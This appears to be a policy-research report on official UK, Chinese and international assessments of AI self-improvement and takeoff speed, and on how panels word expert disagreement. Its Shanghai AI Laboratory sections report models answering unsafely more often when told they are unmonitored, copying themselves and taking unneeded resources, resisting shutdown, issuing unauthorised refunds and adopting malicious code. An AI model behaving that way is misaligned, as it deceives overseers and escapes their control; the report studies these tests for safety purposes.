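A rule on internal training would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could regulate research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but it could not send inspectors into OpenAI's or Anthropic's offices in California. The UK could make access to its market conditional on such inspections, though a company in the middle of a takeoff might not care much about British sales.

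### Who raised self-improvement

The first panel on 13 October consisted of Kokotajlo, his former OpenAI colleague Steven Adler, and the AI researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next, followed by AISI's director and two senior officials, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

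*AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo accused the industry of building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them. Kokotajlo also told MPs that some of OpenAI's internal research and forecasts had never been made public. Adler described resistance within OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, but conceded that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024.

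The committee largely adopted the first panel's concern about control. It cites answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 to support its statement that AI is outpacing risk management. Those answers almost certainly come from the first panel, since it opened the inquiry. The committee's summary makes no finding on self-improvement and mentions neither an automated feedback loop nor Kokotajlo's date for one.

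The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, raised the subject on 30 November, when the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs, questioned Burnham. In Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he said companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". This went further than AISI's primer, which says people still direct the research. Burnham replied by reading from the directors' letter, which calls it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

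### The government's response

After the October hearing, Byrne complained that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. The government's formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is due by 18 January 2027.

In a partial answer on 30 November, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international compact during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Self lists the four "guardrails" Burnham wants countries to agree on: human control, transparency, independent checks and protection against misuse. Byrne welcomed the overlap with his committee's report.

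The two proposals overlap mostly in principle, because the committee wants powers in UK law and Burnham proposed an international agreement. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to examine models before other countries act, but a compact covering the leading American and Chinese companies would need their governments' consent. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, negotiators who start when the UK takes over the presidency will have about two years to reach an agreement before then.

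## Chinese official and state-affiliated assessments

Chinese leaders, most prominently President Xi Jinping in July 2026, have repeatedly warned that people could lose control of AI. However, no Chinese official body appears to have published an estimate of how fast AI would improve if it did its own research. The most detailed Chinese tests related to automated research come from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, and they measure whether AI deceives its developers, not how much it speeds up their work.

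### Who speaks for the government

| Kind of source | Examples | How far it speaks for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Party and state leaders | Speeches by Xi Jinping, Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang | Fully, but in general terms |
| Standards bodies | The AI Safety Governance Framework | The internet regulator guides the work, but the text is not binding |
| State-backed laboratories and institutes | Shanghai AI Laboratory, university centres | They may influence policy, but their findings are not government positions |
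| Independent organisations | Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise | Not at all |
| Individual scientists | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Only for themselves |

In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Chinese Communist Party's seven-person Politburo Standing Committee, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected threat. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), he added that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. The analogy implies that safety measures allow a country to develop AI faster.

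Premier Li Qiang went further in June 2026, warning that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). A month later, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said AI was advancing at "staggering speed" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a US institute that warns of human extinction from AI, compiled the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection is one-sided. Xi's remark about speed describes current progress and does not predict that AI will start to accelerate its own development.

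China has not yet passed a law on advanced AI in response to these warnings. China's legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The legislature added AI to the cybersecurity law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the change created no new binding duties for AI developers.

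### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The closest thing to an official Chinese assessment of AI risk is the framework published by TC260, a committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), by Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes how the internet regulator guided the project and how laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) goes further and describes version 2.0 as drafted by the Chinese government, with help from these groups.

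Both versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* cover AI that escapes human control. The official English text of version 1.0 (2024) describes a risk that AI will acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The English text of version 2.0 says that self-awareness "cannot be excluded", according to China Daily (2025). This wording sounds less certain, but the difference comes from the translation, because the Chinese text of version 1.0 already used 不排除 ("cannot be ruled out").

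Two other Chinese terms are easy to misread. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a Chinese statement about "AI safety" may be about protecting systems from hackers. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") in Chinese writing on AI. The word can mean that a system no longer works as its rules or users intend, or that people can no longer manage it. A shopping assistant that issues unauthorised refunds is out of control in the first sense, even if people can still switch it off.

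Version 2.0 gave more guidance on addressing the danger. A new appendix puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI, with people keeping the power to make final decisions at critical stages. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes, because it brought existential risks into policy.

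If TC260 counted the training of each new model as a critical stage, its principle would rule out recursive self-improvement as AISI defines it, a loop without human intervention, but it would not rule out a fast takeoff. The warning about self-awareness is even less relevant to speed, because a system could accelerate AI research without being self-aware, and a self-aware system might be no better at that research than today's models.

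According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, TC260 revised the framework after one year because AI had advanced faster than expected and chatbots had turned into agents. Another revision followed a year later. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered version 3.0 in September 2026, two weeks after reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

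The more practical documents pay less attention to extreme risks. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, published a week after version 2.0, do not explicitly address frontier risks. A 90-page TC260 report on AI agents lists 11 threats and deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets these proposals as a sign of some concern about control.

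### How Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for uncontrolled research

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can routinely deploy models in the green zone, need stronger safeguards for those in the yellow zone, and must suspend development, deployment or both for those in the red zone. The laboratory also promotes an "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should ideally improve in step with capability.

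One of the seven test areas in AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is "uncontrolled AI R&D", which the project's website defines broadly as AI research outside intended control. For its tests, the laboratory used a much narrower definition, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during development but secretly pursues others. This form of deception could occur whether AI research was fast or slow.

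*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the first experiment, researchers told each model that its purpose was to become more capable and that safety work might hold it back. They then sent it prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and told it either that they were monitoring its answers or that they were not.

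The safety score is 1 minus the increase in the share of unsafe answers when the model is supposedly unmonitored. A score below 0.8, which means an increase of more than 20 percentage points, puts a model in the yellow zone. DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 13% of the prompts when monitored and 35% when unmonitored, for a score of 0.78. The laboratory notes that this was below the threshold, yet claims in its summary that no model crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled research.

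In a second experiment, the laboratory asked models to judge whether their own answers were safe. It told them that a poor safety record could delay their progress, so a deceptive model might be more lenient when monitored. Almost all the models were stricter. The laboratory considered this experiment closer to real AI development and concluded that current systems posed no risk of uncontrolled research.

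That conclusion is too strong. The researchers told the models whether anyone was watching, so a model that suspected a trick could behave well in both conditions. They also left out AI agents, which do most of the automated research inside AI companies. The laboratory acknowledges that its two scenarios cover only part of the development process, and that current methods cannot reliably define a red line for uncontrolled research. The rule to suspend development therefore has no measurable trigger in the area most relevant to a takeoff.

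### Self-replication tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that models could copy themselves when told to. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested whether models would do so without being told. It put each model in charge of an overloaded online service and gave it access to a group of computers. The model could relieve the load by adding copies of the service.

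| Model | Runs in which it made a copy | Runs in which it made more copies than needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% |
| QwQ-32b (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 90% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70b (Meta) | 0% | 0% |

Copying was often the right response, since a human administrator would also have added capacity. The last column is more worrying because it shows models taking resources they did not need. The laboratory defines self-replication as copying a model's software and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But models such as Claude and o4-mini ran on their owners' computers and connected to the test over the internet, so they could copy only the surrounding software.

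The laboratory also told o4-mini not to use the group's resources, and the model then made copies in only 20% of runs (two of ten). When the researchers added that it would be shut down if it failed, this rose to 30% (three of ten). They interpreted the increase of one run as a response to survival pressure.

Copying alone does not make a model more capable. It matters for a takeoff mostly because it could help AI escape human control or gain computers for research.

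### Agents that change themselves

The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to addressing self-improvement. It cites METR's seven-month doubling time as a reason to test new models and prepare for sudden changes in their behaviour. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied "misevolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it stores memories and collects tools. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several Chinese systems.

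In one test, 11 models worked from memories of actions that had previously earned good feedback. Ten of them behaved unsafely in at least 90% of customer service cases, for example by offering refunds without permission. Without the memories, none of the ten did so in more than 10% of cases. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never behaved unsafely, with or without the memories. An agent can therefore learn unsafe behavior without retraining. If research agents learned in the same way, they could pick up shortcuts that raised their test scores without improving the next model.

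In another test, agents that had built up their own tools adopted malicious code from the internet in 82% to 95% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that simple reminders offer only superficial protection, though the effect varied widely between models. A reminder cut the rate from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Self-modification did not always make agents less safe. For 48 hours, the researchers let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and edit the files that set their behaviour. They then gave four models a file that one of the agents had rewritten. All four resisted attacks at least slightly better than before, perhaps because many posts on the site were about security. The agents changed their instructions but did not build a better model, so the experiment does not show whether an improvement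 loop would accelerate.

The update also includes a new replication test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down an agent's copies and the agent can escape only by setting up a separate service. Fourteen of the 21 model versions never managed this, while one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and the researchers had told them their main job was to keep the service running. The test therefore measures how well older models followed an instruction, not whether today's models would try to keep themselves running without being told to.

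Liu and colleagues judged the current risks "manageable" but called for continuous monitoring. Results from Concordia AI's own monitoring platform suggest that the situation has since become more worrying. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests might explain part of the rise.

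### Chinese experts in international groups

Two Chinese scientists sit on the UN panel that described self-improving systems as a possible long-term development: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. A commentary from Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praises the panel's consensus and its attention to developing countries. It mentions that agents could escape control but does not discuss self-improvement or include it in its long list of subjects that deserve more study.

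Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name, given by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety. "Network" also describes a group of existing institutions better than "association", which suggests a single body.

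Some of China's best-known computer scientists have taken a clearer position on self-improvement than any official body. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Bengio and Hinton in proposing a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Yao and Zhang were also on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. These four and the head of Concordia AI were 5 of the 14 members that Casper and Mindermann list.

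### Chinese views of recursive self-improvement

In July 2026, Zhou and Xue joined Bengio and others for discussions of recursive self-improvement, open models and global governance at a forum hosted by Concordia AI during China's main AI conference in Shanghai. The head of a state-backed laboratory can now discuss self-improvement in public at an event where Xi has spoken, but such discussions are not government forecasts.

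A major Chinese state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That judgement could change quickly if AI automated research sooner than the think tank expects. In a report described in the same newsletter, experts at the World Internet Conference, a Chinese state-backed event, took the threat of superintelligence to human survival more seriously and proposed that the UN coordinate the response.

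The government's economic policy assumes that faster AI adoption is good for China. In January 2026, CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, called for a "safety core" inside a "development flywheel" in which innovation and adoption drive each other (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*, 2026). This feedback loop works through companies and customers, not through AI that designs better AI.

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion held before the Xi-Trump meeting in May 2026, one participant said AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. That indecision would explain why Chinese leaders warn about loss of control while state institutes disagree about how urgent the risk is.

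### Real concern, diplomacy or domestic control?

If the warnings were mainly diplomatic, China would aim them at foreigners, and there is some evidence that it does. TC260 wrote version 1.0 partly to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it published the first two versions in both Chinese and English. An analyst told Axios, in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

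But Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was primarily for a domestic audience, and their evidence is stronger. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event the week before the UN General Assembly met. At the UN, China instead promoted an initiative to spread the use of AI. Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organisations to turn the framework's risk grades into a formal standard, which suggests the document was not meant only for show. Version 3.0 came out shortly before a meeting between Xi and Trump, but the first two versions had also appeared in September, so its timing is weak evidence about the intended audience.

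Domestic concern about AI can be about something other than runaway AI. China's binding AI rules have so far dealt mostly with politically sensitive content. The party would see any AI beyond human control as beyond its own control too, and because it wants to control everything, its fear of such a system can be sincere. But it may regulate chatbots' political answers long before it regulates automated research.

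The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence than speeches, because safety measures take time and money. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy elsewhere, so this does not show that China is unusually insincere. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong international commitments.

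The evidence suggests that Chinese officials are genuinely concerned about losing control of AI, though their views are unsettled. There is much less evidence that they expect a fast takeoff. A binding rule that required human approval before AI could train its successor, and that delayed a Chinese company's work, would be much stronger evidence of that expectation than another speech.

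## How official documents present disagreement among experts

Official documents often acknowledge that experts disagree about the speed of AI takeoff, but they rarely report how many experts hold each view or how likely those experts think each outcome is. US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have rules for expressing uncertainty more precisely. No official body appears to have applied either set of rules to takeoff speed.

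### Six ways to word a disagreement

| Device | Example | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Range of plausible outcomes | Bengio and colleagues call a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030 | The writers could not rule out any of the three |
| "Some" against "others" | Some experts expect a plateau, "yet others think that progress will accelerate further" | At least a few experts hold each view |
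| Survey median | The forecasting pilot's 20% for specialists and 8% for superforecasters | Half of each group gave that figure or a higher one, but the spread is unknown |
| Conditional statement | If each advance that speeds up AI research also helps the next, "decades of progress could happen in years" | What might follow from the condition, but not whether the condition will hold |
| Named dissent | In 2002, the US Energy Department disputed other agencies' view that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | Who disagrees, and about what |
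| Silence | The United Nations panel lists "self-improving agents" as a long-term possibility and gives no opposing view | Very little, since members may have agreed, compromised or never discussed it |

The "some" and "others" sentence would read the same whether 5% or 95% of experts expected acceleration, and it doesn't identify who is on each side. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their contributors "differ on some points" but don't list the points or the people. Their writing group includes both Tom Davidson, who models explosive growth, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. A minister probably can't tell who holds which view, though a reader who knows the field can guess.

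Median forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against later results. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach a score of 55% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by 2027 and a score of 75% by 2030. The United Nations panel reported a top score of 88% in 2026. Even if the two figures cover slightly different sets of problems, the experts clearly underestimated how fast scores would rise.

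Conditional statements are easy to misread because the alarming outcome comes after the condition. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) advise climate scientists to consider judging the cause and the effect separately. Suppose experts see a 30% chance that AI research will become self-reinforcing and, if it does, a 60% chance that decades of progress will happen in years. The overall chance of such rapid progress by this route is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. A reader who sees only the conditional statement could easily think the chance is 60%.

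Readers learn the most about a disagreement when a document names who dissented. The 2002 Iraq estimate recorded the Energy Department's objection in its classified text. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. According to the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on whether agencies express uncertainty properly. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) directs analysts to point out significant differences between agencies to their readers. The international AI panels have no equivalent practice for disagreements about takeoff speed.

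### Words tied to probabilities

US intelligence agencies have struggled with vague wording for decades. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 in which analysts put percentages on their judgements in two major series of reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203 instead ties seven verbal terms to fixed probability ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also uses seven terms, but with different ranges.

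| US intelligence term | Probability | Climate panel term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

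A 60% chance is "likely" on the scale US intelligence analysts use, but "about as likely as not" on the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event it calls "likely" may be almost certain. An international AI panel that adopted either scale would have to print the numbers next to the words, since readers in different countries would interpret the words differently.

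Both systems separate likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which reflects how well supported a judgement is. For example, a doctor can be highly confident that a treatment works for only 10% of patients. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

The US system defines confidence less clearly than likelihood. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required confidence levels without defining them, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies used the term inconsistently. The current version explains what confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still does not define "low" or "high".

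The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a more explicit method. Its report writers rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels. In their guidance for the panel, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell writers to report only the two ratings, without a confidence level, when evidence is limited and agreement is low. They also tell writers not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

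This method suits AI takeoff well. Experts largely agree that AI already helps with research at leading companies, and the evidence for this is growing. But evidence is limited and agreement is low on whether full automation would make progress keep accelerating. For a quantity that could be positive or negative, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe the conditions for each. Authors writing about AI would explain how the answer depends on r, the returns to research effort, and list the measurements that would help to estimate it, which would tell readers much more than a statement that experts disagree.

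Readers can misunderstand even fixed terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people may interpret the same word differently when the consequences seem larger, so ministers might take "unlikely" to mean one thing for a delayed product and another for human extinction. A 10% chance of dying also sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so it helps to report both figures.

### One forecast, three messages

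In a hypothetical example, a minister receives an assessment of the forecast that automating AI research will make AI progress at least ten times faster by the end of 2030.

If officials write that a fast takeoff is "plausible", a minister learns only that they would not dismiss it. The word has no fixed probability range, so one minister might reasonably take it to mean 5% and another 40%. Knowing this is enough to justify an emergency plan but not to decide how much to spend on one.

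If officials write that there is a "roughly even chance" of acceleration, the minister knows they put the probability between 45% and 55%. Acceleration is then one of the main cases to plan for, and a precaution that is justified whenever the probability exceeds 30% is worth taking.

"Low confidence" means that the evidence for a judgement is weak, not that the event is unlikely. Officials might write that AI progress is likely to accelerate, and add in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgement. A minister would learn that they put the chance of acceleration at 55% to 80%, but that their evidence is thin and new information could change their minds. The sensible response is to pay for better evidence and to prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

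A precise estimate can hide how experts disagree. If half of them put the chance of a fast takeoff at 90% and the other half at 10%, the average is 50%, although nobody believes that figure. The estimate could change sharply once it became clear which half was right. A minister reading it would therefore need to know why the two groups disagree and what evidence would settle the question.

### How the Georgetown workshop mapped the disagreement

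The Georgetown workshop of July 2025 brought together people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Toner and colleagues published the results in January 2026. Their university report has no official standing, but an official panel could copy the method.

Participants held very different views on how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they broadly agreed that one was possible and that governments and companies should start preparing. They also reported that companies were already using their best models, often before release, to build better ones. One employee of a frontier company had used internal AI tools to create about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than one person could have made by hand. Participants generally wanted more transparency about such work, but disagreed about whether it should be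 mandatory and how much the public should see.

The participants with strong views on how far automation could go fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every domain. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues name a text for each view: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

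The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. The organisers described four.

| Model | What happens to AI research | What people do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | The boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times | Almost nothing in the end | Faster progress soon removes each new bottleneck |
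| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but AI's abilities level off early | A shrinking share of the work | Research yields too little to drive further gains |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks speed up, but the overall pace stays manageable | The tasks AI cannot do, such as devising new research programmes | Those tasks remain hard to automate |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast | New kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Further progress keeps needing new human contributions |

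Official texts tend to treat a fast takeoff and the removal of people from research as one event. The expanding pie is a useful addition because it separates the two.

Several assumptions divide the two clusters. The most important may be whether AI can learn to do "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context and are hard to grade. Participants also disagreed about whether a shortage of compute would hold research back, how far AI could exceed the best people at skills such as designing experiments, and how quickly success in AI research would carry over to other fields. If that spread is slow, governments could use the time to prepare.

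### Could new evidence settle the matter?

Toner and colleagues conclude that the dispute will be hard to settle in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress will say that this speeds up the automation of the rest. Sceptics can reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle sooner.

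METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This doubling could be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Amdahl's law also predicts a doubling if AI does half of the work instantly and people do the other half at their old pace. In that case, progress could never become more than twice as fast without further automation.

Tests of AI's research abilities have a similar limitation. The workshop report ranks these abilities from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, up to setting research strategy. When Toner and colleagues wrote it, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Clear evidence from the top level might arrive only shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, which would give some earlier warning.

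Their conclusion holds for any single result, but it is probably too pessimistic about many results together. Suppose that people who expect fast progress give each of ten test results a 70% chance of occurring, and sceptics give each a 40% chance. Each result is only 1.75 times as likely if the first group is right, but all ten occurring together is about 270 times as likely if the results are independent. Real results are seldom independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a group that repeatedly had to explain away surprises should eventually lose confidence.

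Some measurements would also help to tell the four models apart. Evidence would favour the fizzle if AI did more and more of the research while AI progress stayed flat, and the expanding pie if researchers kept moving into new kinds of work that AI could not do. Both sides would need to write down in advance which results would change their minds, so that they could not reinterpret the results later. They have shown some willingness to cooperate. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and others published a list of points they agreed on, which grew out of the workshop.

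The workshop cannot show how common each view is, because the organisers chose the participants and Toner and colleagues do not report how many belonged to each cluster. Kapoor took part in the discussions but could not help write the report, although two of its diagrams are based on his. An official panel could combine the workshop's method with a survey of a much broader group.

### The case for even-handed wording

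A report that many governments commission has to be acceptable to people who disagree. In the foreword to the 2024 interim report, published by the UK government, Bengio wrote that its contributors had tried to handle expert disagreement with "intellectual honesty". Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN panel's value comes from its independence. If such a panel backed one side and proved wrong, governments might also ignore its findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the evidence is better.

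Even-handed wording doesn't guarantee acceptance. The United States declined to sign the 2026 International AI Safety Report despite its careful hedging. Because its writers have the final say on the text, the report could describe the size of a disagreement without taking sides.

Thin evidence is a good reason to be cautious about stating a probability. A figure such as 35% can look like a measurement when it is a guess. According to Mastrandrea and colleagues, groups also tend to converge on a view someone has already expressed and then become too sure of it. If a panel negotiated a single probability, the number might reflect only the confidence of its most persuasive member.

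As a remedy, the same guidance suggests that all members write down their estimates before the discussion starts. The UN panel could also publish all 40 estimates anonymously, so that readers could see whether members clustered around one value or split into two camps. Some of the 40 work on subjects such as ethics or children's rights and may know little about the pace of AI progress, so the panel would also need to show the estimates of members who study it separately from the rest.

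### The case against it

Even-handed wording can make expert opinion look more evenly divided than it is. If nine in ten experts expected steady progress, a sentence with one clause for them and one for everyone else would greatly exaggerate the minority's support. Nobody has a reliable count of expert views on takeoff speed, so it is unclear whether the current wording overstates how many experts expect an explosion or how many expect a plateau.

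Counting how many experts hold each view would help ministers distinguish a fringe view from a deep split, but it would not show who was right, as the FrontierMath forecasts demonstrate. Ministers would learn more from the experts' reasons and track records, so the workshop's list of assumptions is more useful than a bare statement that experts disagree.

Critics can also object that a sufficiently cautious text gives no guidance. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against making findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning", and ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong.

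Bengio and colleagues reply that policymakers could underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances that never become practical. They therefore want governments to plan for several scenarios. As with the OECD and UK exercises, such planning helps more with cheap precautions than with expensive ones.

A divided panel could still agree on a minimum probability. If its members put the chance of a tenfold acceleration by 2030 at anywhere from 5% to 60%, all of them could sign a statement that it was at least 5%. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage this kind of attention to unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. A 5% minimum would be enough to justify reporting rules and emergency plans, but a government considering a halt to AI research would need to know much more about where in the range the actual probability lay.

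## How official wording changed from Bletchley to late 2026

In October 2023, the UK government published a warning that AI could speed up its own development and leave people less time to prepare. A week later, at Bletchley Park, it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that left this idea out. The summit texts from Seoul and Paris also omitted it, as did the call for control of frontier AI that leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued in September 2026. Governments included language about human control in 2023 and 2024, dropped it in Paris in 2025 and brought it back in 2026.

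### The UK papers of October 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the term's meaning changes as models improve. In late 2023, when AI agents often got stuck in loops, it covered the models behind ChatGPT. Leaders who used the term in September 2026 meant far more capable systems.

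The paper describes AI research automation in plain words. AI was already helping researchers write code, produce training data and improve model designs, and further automation might "accelerate the pace of AI progress significantly". A section headed "Loss of control" describes two ways that people could lose control. They may hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, or the systems may seek influence for themselves. The paper mentions self-improvement only in passing. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" appear only in the footnotes, and the main text uses "advanced general-purpose AI agents".

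The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) goes further. It previews the five scenarios that GO-Science later published in full. In one, a company sells a system as AGI, and cautious tests suggest it may be able to improve itself. People worry that it could evade its guardrails and carry out its own training runs, and some researchers think this could lead to the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence.

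The annex also gives reasons to avoid the term AGI. A model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as people. Experts defined AGI differently and expected it anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. Many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in saying so. An official who avoided the term for these reasons could still have taken rapid AI progress seriously.

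Both papers carry notices that they are not government policy, which gave their writers more freedom than diplomats have.

### What survived at Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) kept the term "frontier" and almost the same definition. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" rather than loss of control. The signatories warned of possible catastrophic harm and called the rate of change in AI "rapid and uncertain", but did not mention AGI, superintelligence, automated research or self-improvement.

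The hosts knew about all of the omitted subjects, because they had published papers on them days earlier. But a joint text has to be acceptable to every government that signs it. If each of the 29 parties independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a term, and one objection was enough to remove it, the term would survive only 23% of the time, even though nearly all of them would accept it. The UK may also have decided that keeping a disputed term was not worth losing China or the United States, both of which took part.

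In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on more specific wording in Seoul, this time without China. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three texts from the summit. The ministers recognised severe risks from models that could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. This wording is easier to test than Bletchley's "issues of control", because an evaluator can check whether a model copies itself.

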